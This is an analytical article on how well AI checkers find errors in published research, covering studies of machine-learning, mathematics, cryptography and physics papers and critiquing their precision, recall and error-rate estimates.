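Handmer published the individual flags, so Torrey could examine them. An audit of economics papers that circulated shortly before the November 2026 US midterm elections was harder to assess. Kelkar (2026) recounts in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* that an anonymous author had two agents, one based on Claude and the other on ChatGPT, try to replicate analyses by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, known for their work on inequality. A third agent checked the results. The audit reported a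 number of problems, and the economist Tyler Cowen publicized it on his blog.

Zucman called this a hit job and said that science is not done this way. The anonymous author had posted a summary of the results without the data or code, so nobody could check the audit. Using two agents from different companies is a sensible precaution against errors specific to one model, but if both make the same mistake about a dataset, the third may well accept it. Kelkar, who teaches at Berkeley alongside Saez and Zucman, expects AI-driven review to produce "more heat than light" and to reduce public trust in research unless scientific publishing changes fundamentally.

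### "Clear errors" in most articles

Handmer's audit focused on famous astrophysics papers. Mike Thelwall of the University of Sheffield tried something similar on about 34,000 ordinary articles from eight journals of the open-access publisher MDPI, on subjects from the humanities to agronomy. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* reports this as a follow-up test of whether models might wrongly call an article retracted because they had noticed errors in it.

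The prompt asked three open-weight models whether each article contained any clear errors in the design or application of its research methods, and told them not to mention potential errors that they were unsure about. All three answered yes for most of the articles:

| Model | Articles with a yes or no answer | "Clear errors" | Lowest journal | Highest journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33,879 | 99% | *Humanities*, 97% | *Sustainability*, almost 100% |
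| GPT-OSS 120B | 33,921 | 89% | *Humanities*, 58% | *Sustainability*, 95% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 25,916 | 80% | *Humanities*, 58% | *Healthcare* and *Sustainability*, 86% |

DeepSeek's total is lower because it often replied with a paragraph instead of the required format. *Humanities* had the fewest claimed errors, perhaps because its articles have less formal method to criticize. But the rates varied more by model than by journal. If the answers mostly reflected real errors, models given the same journal should have produced similar rates. For *Humanities*, the rate was 97% with Gemma and 58% with the other two models.

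Thelwall also checked the claims for 30 articles by hand. Some were wrong, and others correctly identified trivial slips, such as "increasing" instead of "decreasing" or a number missing its decimal point. His prompt was about research methods, so he was not looking for slips like these. Only two of the 30 articles had a plausible methodological problem, and both were too complex for him to be sure.

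These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 is far more capable than any of them. Thelwall also used a single prompt, with no second step to check the answers. So the percentages are a poor guide to what the best checkers can do now. But they do show that telling a model to report only errors it is sure of may achieve very little.

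## A GPT-5 checker applied to 2,500 machine-learning papers

Rechecking each possible error that a model flags may work better than putting a warning in the prompt. Bianchi and colleagues built a checker that does this using GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in late 2025. They ran it on 2,500 papers that had passed peer review at three leading machine-learning venues, the conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR).

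The checker calls GPT-5 several times for each paper:

1. The first call reads the paper and lists possible errors.
2. A second call goes through the list, removes likely false alarms and marks the errors that seem substantive.
3. Further calls sort the remaining errors by type and propose fixes.

In the released code, Together AI's *Reviewing Agents*, the second call receives the whole paper again, along with the first call's reasoning and list of issues. It can check each issue against the relevant passage, not just judge whether the issue sounds plausible. But the same model makes both calls, so whatever misled it the first time may mislead it again. The second call also can't catch an error that the first one missed.

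Bianchi and colleagues limited the checker to objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or table, because these can be clearly verified. They left out novelty, importance and writing quality, which they consider subjective. The limit to objective mistakes also excludes some of the worst problems a machine-learning paper can have. For example, a team may compare its new method only with badly tuned alternatives and still report every number correctly.

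### What the checker flagged

The checker flagged an average of 4.66 errors per paper and at least one error in 99.2% of the papers. Most of the flagged errors were minor, but a sizable share of papers had at least one that GPT-5 marked as potentially substantive.

| Outlet | Flags per paper, earliest period | Flags per paper, 2025 | Increase | Papers with a potentially substantive error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
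| ICLR | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 | 27% | 23.8% |
| NeurIPS | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 | 55% | 30.8% |
| TMLR | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 | 10% | 36.0% |

The whole scan was cheap. At less than 50 cents per paper, it would have cost under $1,250.

### Two theorems that failed

The false graph theorem mentioned earlier came from a paper on graph neural networks. These networks take as input a graph, which is a set of nodes with connections between some of them. Each node starts with a number describing it. Each layer calculates a new number for every node, and a last step combines the numbers into one representation of the graph.

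According to the theorem, this representation is injective, meaning that two different graphs never get the same one, if each function inside the network is injective. The checker flagged an unjustified step that the rest of the proof depended on.

A theorem can be true even if its proof is wrong, so the human reviewer looked for a counterexample. For the two graphs, the reviewer chose a layer that turns 0 into 1, 1 into 0, 2 into 3 and 3 into 2.

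| | Starting numbers | After one layer | All numbers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First graph | 0 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Second graph | 1 and 3 | 0 and 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

The layer never turns two different numbers into the same one, so it meets the theorem's condition. But the last step puts the numbers from before and after the layer into a single unordered collection, and that collection is the same for both graphs. The theorem is therefore false as stated. (The network could have told these two graphs apart if it had kept track of which layer each number came from.)

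The checker also flagged a 2020 ICLR paper on optimal control, the study of how to choose actions over time. Its proof used data from actions chosen uniformly at random to bound a model's errors under any other policy, or rule for choosing actions. The proof divided the policy's probability density by the density of the random choices and assumed that this ratio was at most the size of the action space.

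Suppose actions are chosen evenly at random from an interval of length A, so their density is 1/A. A policy that chooses evenly within a narrower window of width w has density 1/w there. The ratio of the two densities is A/w, which grows without limit as the window shrinks. The policy in the proof was deterministic, meaning it always picked the same action in a given situation. That is like a window of width zero, for which the ratio does not exist. The human reviewer concluded that this mistake invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

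Some substantive errors are much easier to confirm. A 2021 ICLR paper gave the derivative of log(1 + e^−μ) as −μ/(1 + e^μ), when the numerator should be −1. Setting μ to 0 shows the error, because the paper's formula gives 0 instead of −1/2.

### How often the flags were right

To estimate precision, human experts examined 316 flags from 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They considered 86 of the confirmed errors substantive. For a random sample of this size, the margin of error would be about four percentage points.

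Many of the false alarms came from text-recognition mistakes like the missing square root. In another case, the checker paired an "else" with the wrong "if" in an algorithm whose indentation showed the correct pairing. Better reading of PDFs should prevent many of these errors, but it would not have helped with a paper that used the letter Z for a list of probabilities. The checker flagged this notation as a mistake, although the paper clearly defined Z. Machine-learning papers commonly use z for raw scores that have not yet been converted to probabilities.

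The experts were the study's own authors, who had an interest in the checker doing well. They also saw its explanation, and a confident explanation can make a doubtful flag seem right. The two theorems above are convincing because any reader can repeat the reasoning, but Bianchi and colleagues chose which examples to print. Confirmation from independent experts or the flagged papers' authors would have been stronger.

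Precision could also be different for most of the 2,500 papers, which had no flags that the checker had marked as substantive. All 60 papers had at least one. Precision might be higher for the others, since a wrong cross-reference is easy to identify correctly, or lower, if the checker tended to report false errors in papers with few real ones.

Overall precision would be about 68% if it were 83.2% for papers with a substantive flag but only 60% for the rest. This assumes that 30% of all papers have a substantive flag and that those papers average 5.3 flags each, based on 316 flags from 60 papers.

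The share of papers with substantive errors is even less certain, because the human reviewers sometimes disagreed with the checker, and with one another, about which errors were substantive. In one paper on learning from small datasets, the authors swapped a logarithm and an integral, which is not generally allowed. The checker rated this as minor, but the human reviewer rated it as substantive because the step was supposed to justify the paper's main objective. Bianchi and colleagues advise caution about the exact counts.

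### What it missed, and what it could fix

The checker found 54 of the 90 planted errors, a recall of 60%. The margin of error would be about ten percentage points if these were 90 independent tests, but it is larger because the errors were in only five of the team's own papers. GPT-5 may also have seen the original papers in training, which would make an altered formula easier to spot.

Newer models probably miss fewer errors. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 81.1% of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in a different set of machine-learning papers.

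Bianchi and colleagues also tested whether the checker could fix the errors it found. It proposed fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed errors and returned "No immediate fix" for the other 33. Human reviewers judged 157 of the proposed fixes to be correct.

The study's abstract contains a percentage with the wrong denominator, one of the kinds of mistake the checker is supposed to catch. Of the 240 errors, 157 (65.4%) had a correct fix. The abstract gives this share as 75.8%, which is the share of the 207 proposed fixes that were correct.

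The correct fixes were often small. A 2024 ICLR paper tried to prove that a formula was a norm, a measure of size that obeys certain rules. One is that the size of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the sizes. The proof treated the two as equal, which is false even for ordinary numbers, since 3 and −3 each have size 3 but their sum has size 0. The checker proposed replacing the equals sign with "less than or equal to" and adding a missing absolute value elsewhere in the proof. The human reviewer agreed that these changes made the proof correct.

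That proof may have another problem. The formula adds up the differences between a matrix's columns, so it gives zero for any matrix whose columns are all the same. A norm can be zero only when every entry is zero. The study paraphrases its examples, so the original paper may have dealt with this elsewhere. If it did not, both the checker and the reviewer overlooked a more serious error than the ones they fixed.

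### From flags to errors

The 4.66 flags per paper include false alarms and leave out everything the checker missed. Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds an estimate for the missed errors:

4.66 × 0.832 ≈ 3.9 real errors flagged per paper

3.9 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 6.5 real errors per paper in total

This assumes that precision was the same in papers without a substantive flag, and that accidental errors are as easy to find as planted ones. Neither assumption is safe, and the result changes a good deal without them:

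| Precision | Recall | Real errors flagged per paper | Estimated total per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 60% | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 68% | 60% | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| 83% | 80% | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| 83% | 40% | 3.9 | 9.7 |

A typical paper probably contains several objective errors, but the data are insufficient to tell whether the average is five or ten. The estimate depends heavily on recall, which was estimated from only five papers.

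The claim that almost every paper has an error is better supported. 程 (2026) covered the study for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI under the headline *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, which translates in part as "99.2% of top journals have problems", but the article correctly describes these as papers with at least one flag.

A rough calculation suggests that about 98% of the papers have at least one real error among their flags, so the headline number is only slightly too high. If flags fell on papers at random, with an average of 4.66 each, about 0.9% of papers would have none, which is close to the actual 0.8%. Removing the false alarms at random would lower the average to 3.9 and leave about 2% of papers without a real error among their flags. The word "problems" in the headline is more misleading than the number, because a single wrong figure reference is enough to put a paper among the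 98%.

### Are newer papers worse?

Bianchi and colleagues call the rise in errors a cause for concern and mention tighter deadlines and the faster pace of research. If each year's average includes at least 100 or so papers, the rise at NeurIPS is too large to be explained by sampling chance. The much smaller rise at TMLR could be due to chance.

False alarms are also unlikely to explain the whole increase at NeurIPS. If the checker's precision was 83.2% on the 2021 papers, about 3.2 of the 3.8 flags per paper were real errors. Its precision on the 2025 papers would have to be as low as 54% for their 5.9 flags per paper to include no more real errors than in 2021.

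The rise in errors per paper could reflect longer papers rather than more careless authors. Conferences usually limit the length of the main text but not of the appendices, where many of the proofs are. At a constant error rate per page, papers would have to be about 55% longer to explain the increase at NeurIPS. To reduce the effect of length, Bianchi and colleagues also analyzed just the first ten pages of each paper, which leaves out most of the appendices. They consider the upward trend robust.

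Even a rise within the first ten pages might not mean that authors have become less careful, because those pages may contain more equations and tables than they used to. 程 reports that mathematics and formulas accounted for 54.0% of the errors. If the same share applied in 2021, the average NeurIPS paper then had about two mathematical flags, and that number would have to double to account for the entire increase. Counting errors per equation, or per number printed in a table, would better show whether authors have become less careful.

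The difference between conferences also casts some doubt on a general decline in care. Flags per paper rose by 2.1 in four years at NeurIPS, but by only 1.1 in seven years at ICLR. Many of the same researchers publish at both, so a decline in care should affect the two similarly. Some of the NeurIPS increase may come from changes in what that conference publishes or how its papers are laid out.

The data support the narrower conclusion that a NeurIPS paper from 2025 probably contains more objective errors than one from 2021, which matters to readers whatever the cause. The data are much weaker evidence that research quality has fallen.

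### Later uses and criticism

Three days after the study appeared, Chris Leonard imagined in his peer-review newsletter, Scalene (2025), running a checker like this on all published research to create a "verified, error-free database". By the study's figures, one unsupervised pass would fall far short of that. With 60% recall and correct fixes for 65.4% of the errors found, it would correctly repair about 39% of all errors. In an average paper, it would fix about 2.5 errors and leave four. It would also make about 0.8 inadequate repairs and could damage up to 0.8 correct passages through false alarms. A newer model would do better, but someone would still have to review its changes.

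Madeleine Udell, who works on optimization at Stanford University, discussed the study in a talk to other specialists, *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* (Udell, 2026). She takes the 263 confirmed flags as evidence that specialized audits can find real mistakes, but warns that precision in a sample does not measure how common errors are across all 2,500 papers. Measuring that would require a representative sample and a more thorough audit to compare the checker against.

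Udell's own project does much of what the GPT-5 checker leaves out. Its agents rebuild a paper's experiments from the written description, run the released code and compare the results, so they can find errors that can't be detected from the paper alone. One paper claimed that its method was 2.5 times faster than an alternative, but the released timings showed that it was only 1.32 times faster. In another, the calculation divided by the wrong sample count, which made every confidence interval 41% too wide.

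The agents produced 1,105 flags on 50 optimization papers, or about 22 per paper, compared with 4.66 in the GPT-5 study. They probably reported more, including more false alarms, because they had 40 minutes and access to the code. Optimization papers are unlikely to have nearly five times as many errors as machine-learning papers. This is a good reason not to treat any checker's flag count as a measure of a field's error rate. Udell does not yet know what share of the 1,105 flags are correct, and plans to have authors and other experts judge them.

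## Errors in mathematical papers

Judging some of Udell's flags will mean rerunning experiments. A flag on a mathematical paper can be much quicker to judge, because one counterexample refutes a general claim. Suppose a paper states that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. This is true from n = 0 to n = 39, so a reader who tries a few cases will probably believe it. But for n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Once a checker points this out, anyone with a calculator can confirm that the claim is false without understanding the paper's attempted proof.

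Mathematics also avoids most of the disputes that made the astrophysics audit hard to assess. A proof doesn't rest on unpublished data or on a choice between rival calibrations, and given the definitions, each step either follows or doesn't. This probably makes mathematics the best field for error checkers. However, mathematicians often omit steps they consider obvious, so a checker may flag a missing step when the proof is only brief, not wrong.

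### Five flags in a few dozen papers

In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), Alonso Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own research areas. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five himself. Some of the flags were counterexamples to published theorems.

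This is an excellent result, but five flags is a small sample. If only 55% of such flags were right in the long run, five in a row would still be right about 5% of the time. Castillo-Ramirez also doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers, and warns that the AI finding no mistakes does not mean a paper is correct.

The AI flagged a much smaller share of papers than the GPT-5 checker did. The most likely reason is that Castillo-Ramirez was interested in wrong theorems and proofs, not in wrong cross-references. But the share would also be small if the AI missed most errors.

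He gives one detailed example, from a 2023 paper he wrote with his former doctoral student Ramón Ruiz-Medina. The paper is about sets with symmetries, and about the maps from such a set to itself that respect the symmetries. One such set has four elements, a, a′, b and b′, and a symmetry that swaps a with a′ and b with b′. A map that respects this symmetry and sends b to a must also send b′ to a′. If it leaves a and a′ where they are, it merges b with a and b′ with a′, so it cannot merge only one of these pairs.

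A map's kernel is the record of which elements it merges. The paper is about how many non-reversible maps one must add to the reversible ones to build all the rest by combining them, and the kernels matter for the answer. Castillo-Ramirez had wondered for some time whether a subtle calculation in the last section was entirely correct, so he gave the paper to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol. According to the reply from the model, the proof of Theorem 17 described the kernels of some maps incorrectly, but the theorem still seemed to hold once the description was corrected.

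Ruiz-Medina had noticed the same problem a few months earlier. Their agreement is good evidence that the flag was right, since a person and a model found the problem separately. It is weaker evidence that the model can find errors nobody suspects, because Castillo-Ramirez chose a paper he already doubted.

The model's reply also contained two claims, that the paper describes the kernels incorrectly and that the theorem still holds. The first is much easier to check, because anyone who knows the field can compare the paper's description with the correct one. Confirming the second requires writing out the repaired proof and checking all of it. Castillo-Ramirez says only that the model's opinion gave him some peace of mind.

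He considers the speed of checking the main advantage of this approach. If someone tells him that a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, he can verify it in a few minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. If five of 40 papers are flagged, checking the flags at ten minutes each takes less than an hour, while certifying all 40 papers at two weeks each would take a year and a half. However, checking the flags establishes only that those five papers contain mistakes, not whether the other 35 are correct.

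### A gap in a cryptography preprint

Theorem 17 could apparently be repaired. A more serious case involves a preprint by the cryptographers Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev, originally titled *SNARGs for NP from LWE*. A SNARG is a short proof, sent in a single message, that a statement is true. Checking it takes much less work than checking the full evidence. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and LWE ("learning with errors") is the assumption that certain equations are hard to solve when they contain small random errors.

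zkSecurity's *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, a post by a security company, explains why this mattered. Earlier SNARGs for NP needed idealized models, assumptions that nobody can test, or cryptography too cumbersome to build. Guan and Yogev's version seemed to need only a well-studied assumption that most cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers.

Researchers at Google gave the preprint to an internal language model as a test of its abilities. According to Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, simply asking a model to check a proof often produces a superficial review or invented errors. They used a prompt with five steps instead:

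1. Write a review that only identifies errors and suggests improvements.
2. Criticize that review by verifying every derivation, looking for invented problems and making sure that each claimed error is substantive.
3. Write a revised review.
4. Criticize the revised review in the same way, and make sure that it covers the whole paper, including the appendices.
5. Write the final review.

The prompt also instructed the model to call a proof complete only if it had verified every step, and to tag each gap or unproven assumption.

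The final review flagged a mismatch between a definition and the construction meant to satisfy it. Part of the scheme uses random numbers to condense a long proof into a short digest. The definition required that two proofs which agree on a certain part give the same digest whatever the random numbers are, but the construction guaranteed this only with high probability.

The difference matters even if a mismatch would almost never happen by accident, because an attacker can search for one. If the scheme used 128-bit random numbers and only one in a trillion caused a mismatch, more than 10²⁶ numbers would still cause one. An attacker who found such a number could break the link between a proof and its digest, and might then forge a convincing proof of a false statement. The paper's security argument had assumed that this link was unbreakable.

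Two outside cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, reviewed the preprint and the model's output and confirmed that the flaw was fatal to the argument. Guan and Yogev then agreed and added a note in red to the preprint, saying that the proof of the main theorem had a gap. According to zkSecurity, Guan announced the problem on X a few days after the preprint appeared and said that they did not know how to fix it. Guan and Yogev eventually removed the main claim and kept some of their other results.

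The authors agree with this flag, so it is very well confirmed. It concerns the proof, not the truth of the theorem, and somebody may still build a SNARG for NP from LWE by another method.

The case is much less informative about the method's reliability. Jain and Jin noted that the model also produced some noise (other, less relevant issues). Woodruff and colleagues do not count these, and zkSecurity points out that it is unclear whether any were false alarms. As with Mollick's test of o1, a single success does not establish the false-alarm rate.

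It also can't show how much the self-criticism helped. The specific model and the full text of the rigor rules are not public, so outsiders cannot rerun the test. In its own software audits, zkSecurity has found that a second pass seems to work better when a different agent or model does the reviewing, but it says it does not know why, or whether the effect is real.

### A Higgs theorem that failed in Lean

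A computer can confirm some errors without relying on an expert's judgment of the proof. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs, and its software checks that every step follows from what came before. Translating a paper into such a language is called formalization. A human reader may accept a plausible step without checking it, but Lean rejects a proof with a missing step. Someone who gets stuck formalizing a proof has to find a better argument or consider that the claim may be false.

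This happened to Joseph Tooby-Smith of the University of Bath while he was adding standard results to Physlib, a physics library written in Lean. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (2026), he calls the work a "tick-box exercise". He had picked a widely cited paper, *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model* (Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues, 2006), because he expected it to be easy to formalize and unlikely to be wrong.

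The Higgs field gives elementary particles their mass. The paper is about a popular extension of the standard theory that has two Higgs fields instead of one. A formula called the potential gives the energy for every value of the fields. The potential is stable if the energy never falls below some fixed number. Without this lower limit, the theory would have no state of lowest energy.

Physicists can describe the fields by an overall size K, which is never negative, and a vector k = (k₁, k₂, k₃) of length at most 1, which works much like a direction. The potential is then

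V = K·J₂(k) + K²·J₄(k),

where J₂ and J₄ depend only on the direction. The 2006 paper claimed that the potential is stable exactly when every direction passes a simple test: either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative.

The test looks right because the energy has a minimum along every direction that passes. If J₄ is positive, the K² term eventually outgrows the K term and the energy rises, even if J₂ is negative. If J₄ is zero, only the K term is left, and the energy cannot fall as long as J₂ is not negative.

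But stability requires a single lower bound on the energy that holds in every direction. When J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, the lowest energy in a direction is −J₂²/(4J₄). The test does not rule out this value decreasing without limit as the direction changes.

Tooby-Smith found a potential for which this happens. It has J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². J₄ is never negative, and it is zero only if k₁ is 1. Since k has length at most 1, k₂ must then be 0, so J₂ is 0 as well. Every direction passes the test. The trouble appears in the directions k = (cos θ, −sin θ, 0) as the angle θ shrinks:

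| θ | J₂ | J₄ | Lowest energy in that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | −1 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 10° | −0.17 | 0.00023 | about −33 |
| 1° | −0.017 | 0.000000023 | about −3,300 |
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At exactly 0° the energy is always zero. At angles just beside it the energy can fall without limit, so the potential is unstable even though it passes the test. The paper's main theorem on stability reworks the same test, so it is false too.

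Tooby-Smith proved in Lean that this potential passes the test but is unstable. He also proved a correct replacement for the test, which requires that J₄ is never negative and that a single number c satisfies J₂² ≤ 4cJ₄ in every direction where J₂ is negative. This means that the energy never falls below −c in any direction.

The error probably did little damage. It affects only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and many physicists ignore the J₂ part when they test for stability. Tooby-Smith does not expect it to have a large effect on later work. The current arXiv version of the 2006 paper lists his finding in its references.

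He believes this is the first non-trivial error that formalization has revealed in a research-level physics paper. Because it was also one of the first such papers that anyone had tried to formalize, he worries that the literature contains many more errors. Finding one this early makes it unlikely that such errors are extremely rare, but a single case is far from enough to estimate how common they are, especially since most physics papers depend less on exact theorems than this one does.

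### What each kind of check costs

Tooby-Smith wrote the formalization without extensive use of AI. It builds on existing Lean libraries of mathematics and physics, and the paper presents it in 30 numbered definitions and results, starting with the definition of a Higgs field. A language model can read a paper and list possible errors for a few dollars or less.

A completed formalization takes more work than a model's review but gives much more certainty, because Lean accepts a proof of the paper's theorem only if the theorem follows from the definitions as written. A paper may still contain many errors even if a model reports none.

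The remaining risk is that the formal definitions don't match the paper's. A formalizer could define stability slightly wrongly and then correctly prove a theorem about something else. Lean cannot detect this, so a person has to compare the two sets of definitions. Tooby-Smith considers it an advantage that people wrote and checked all of his formal definitions.

A formalization can also get stuck in Lean when the paper is correct, because the formalizer may be missing a trick that the original authors knew, or the libraries may lack a standard result. The explicit unstable potential is stronger evidence because it shows that the claim itself is false, and a reader can check the numbers in the table above without knowing any Lean.

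Castillo-Ramirez agrees with the Lean community that the mathematical literature needs checking. He considers formalization invaluable when every step has to be right, but too slow and expensive to apply to every paper, and in most cases more than mathematicians need. Formalization also works well alongside language models. A model can search many papers for a likely counterexample, and someone can then formalize only that counterexample, which is usually far less work than formalizing the whole paper.

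The difference in effort is shrinking because language models can now do much of the translation into Lean. zkSecurity says one of its researchers used them to formalize a colleague's recent paper. When a model writes both the definitions and the proofs, people spend a larger share of their work checking that the definitions mean what they should.

### One sign error, three withdrawn manuscripts

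On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released mathematics preprints written by an unreleased internal model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes 722 preprints on 372 problems, in fields from geometry to computer science. The release included a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. The proof stunned leading mathematicians, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026).

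OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, a plus where there should have been a minus or the reverse. A wrong sign can invalidate a proof, for example by making two equal quantities add when the argument needs them to cancel. This error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and with it a construction that two other manuscripts used.

The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) that OpenAI attached an explanation of the gap to each withdrawn manuscript and revised 14 others. In the revisions, it repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and updated an old citation. A spokesperson said the company welcomed scrutiny from mathematicians, tried to correct errors promptly, and withdrew papers it could not repair.

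金融界 does not report who found the sign error, or whether it was a human reader, a language model or an attempted formalization. The spokesperson's remark about scrutiny suggests that outside readers may have helped, but it doesn't establish that they found this error. The withdrawals therefore confirm that the error was real, but they aren't evidence for any particular way of finding errors.

The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, and including the 14 revisions brings the share changed to 2.4%. Neither figure is an error rate, because nobody could have read the collection carefully in a day. At two weeks per manuscript, one mathematician would need about 28 years to certify all of it. An advocacy group of professional mathematicians complained that mathematicians had not asked for this work and urged them to stop cooperating with OpenAI.

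OpenAI had warned readers that the manuscripts were at different stages of checking. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's notice that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The guide marks the groups of papers that come with a Lean formalization. This is very useful to a reader deciding what to trust, because Lean would have rejected the argument with the wrong sign, as long as the formal version matched the written one.

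The two dependent manuscripts would have been harder for a checker that reads one paper at a time. A paper that correctly applies a flawed construction from elsewhere may contain no faulty line, even though its conclusion no longer has a proof. To catch this, the checker has to follow the citation and check the earlier argument too. Once someone has found the original error, though, a list of which papers depend on which is enough to identify the others that need rechecking.

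## Tests with known and planted errors: what checkers miss

Nobody knows how many other mistakes OpenAI's 722 manuscripts contain, so the manuscripts can't show what share of mistakes a checker would find. Researchers can measure this share, called recall, by planting errors, as Bianchi and colleagues did, or by collecting papers whose authors have admitted a mistake.

Admitted errors are real, but a model may recall them instead of detecting them if its training data included the paper and its retraction notice. The record of a paper's errors is also incomplete, because an author who withdraws a paper over one broken lemma has little reason to list its other mistakes. Planting errors in papers newer than the model avoids the recall problem. But language models now plant many of these errors, which adds to the doubt about whether planted errors resemble accidental ones.

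*Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) points out that automatic scoring can also make precision look too low, because it counts real errors outside the list as false alarms.

### Errors that authors admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* presents SPOT, a set of 91 author-confirmed errors from 83 papers. Its builders started with about 27,000 specific complaints about papers, taken from arXiv withdrawals and PubPeer, and kept only errors that a reader could find in the paper itself. They used only papers from 2024 onward to reduce the risk of memorization. The set contains 37 errors in equations or proofs, 27 duplicated or manipulated images, 18 mismatches in data and nine other errors.

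When the test came out in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10.1% of the errors, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick less than 1%. Results varied widely by kind of error. With four attempts at each paper, o3 found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images, while GPT-4.1, a weaker reasoner, found 44% of the duplicated images. Across all the errors, o3 found 18% in one attempt and 38% in four, so a single attempt often missed errors that o3 was able to find.

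The precision figure is harder to interpret, because SPOT treats its list as complete and counts every unlisted flag as false. The list has only about 1.1 errors per paper, so a perfect checker that reported five real errors in every paper would score at most 22%. o3's scores imply that it raised roughly 315 flags, of which about 19 matched the list. If these papers have several small errors each, as machine-learning papers seem to, some of the other flags were probably right.

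SPOT gives some evidence for its rule. Experts reviewed the flags that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro raised on a few withdrawn papers and found only one real error that was not on the list, a surface area printed in square centimeters instead of square meters. In a mathematics paper with a gap that invalidated most of its results, both models flagged only Section 3, the one part the gap did not affect. In a chemistry paper, o3 reported a contradiction between two acid concentrations, but one described the acid before mixing and the other the final mixture. So o3's real precision was probably higher than 6.1%, but there is no reason to think it was good.

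Tianmai Zhang and Neil Abernethy tested models on more papers in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*. They used WithdrarXiv, Rao and colleagues' collection of withdrawn arXiv papers, which has 6,018 papers in its critical-error category. Many of the withdrawal comments mention only "some mistakes". A model and then a person removed the vague and unsuitable cases, leaving 1,225 papers, and Zhang and Abernethy tested the checkers on 245 of them.

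Each model could report up to five problems per paper. o3 found the author-reported error in 48% of the papers when it read PDFs and in 51% when it read the LaTeX code. This is much better than its score on SPOT, partly because half of the papers in this test were in mathematics and few of the errors involved images. o3's recall was 35% on the 48 SPOT errors that do not depend on figures.

Scores also depend heavily on what counts as a match. Zhang and Abernethy counted a success only if two judges, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed that the model had found the author's error. o3 would have scored 80% with Gemini as the only judge and 50% with itself as the only judge. In one case, a checker reported a missing factor in an unnumbered equation, while the author's comment was about equation 13. Gemini judged it "extremely likely" that these were the same equation. Strict matching can reject correct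 findings. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which used the same test papers, describes reviews that correctly identified a problem but did not exactly match the withdrawal comment.

The two judges also estimated precision by reading each paper and deciding whether each reported problem was real. They accepted about 30% of the problems o3 reported, around five times its precision on SPOT. Much of the difference probably arises because a flag no longer had to match a listed error. The estimate still rests only on the judgments of two models, one of which was judging its own output.

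Memorization is a bigger worry here than with SPOT, since some of the papers date from 2007 and their withdrawal comments are public. Zhang and Abernethy turned off web search and cite research suggesting that models rarely memorize individual documents. Their reasoning is reasonable, but they did not test whether it holds for these papers.

### Planting errors that are hard to find

Another weakness of withdrawn papers is that many never went through peer review, so they may be full of errors besides the one the author mentions. This is one reason why Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, planted errors in papers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted. They produced 713 altered papers with one error each:

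1. A model, either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, listed a paper's main claims.
2. For each claim, it rewrote one or more passages so that the claim no longer held.
3. A fresh copy of the same model discarded errors that were invalid or seemed too easy.
4. The model then searched each altered paper for the error, and Xi and colleagues discarded every error it found.

The checkers could list up to ten suspicious passages, with the most serious first. GPT-5 did best, finding 39.1% of the errors across its full list but only 9% with its first passage. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 19.8%, partly because it usually listed about four passages while GPT-5 listed nine.

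These scores are low largely by design. In the last step, GPT-5 searched for 1,358 of its own planted errors, and the 726 it found (53%) were removed from the test. As a result, 39.1% is a poor estimate of the share of planted errors GPT-5 would find in general. Human annotators checked a sample of the planted errors and judged 90% of Gemini's and 97% of GPT-5's to be valid.

Litvak also had to make the errors harder to find, because models found nearly everything in the first version of the psychology test. Deletions were harder to catch than changes to the text. In the final version, the best system (GPT-5.5) caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak removed the details of preregistration and a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful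 referee would ask whether the authors had left anything out, but no system did.

GPT-5.5 also made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper. Nobody checked how many of the others were correct. A recall of 71% is much less useful if an author has to read 51 comments to benefit from it.

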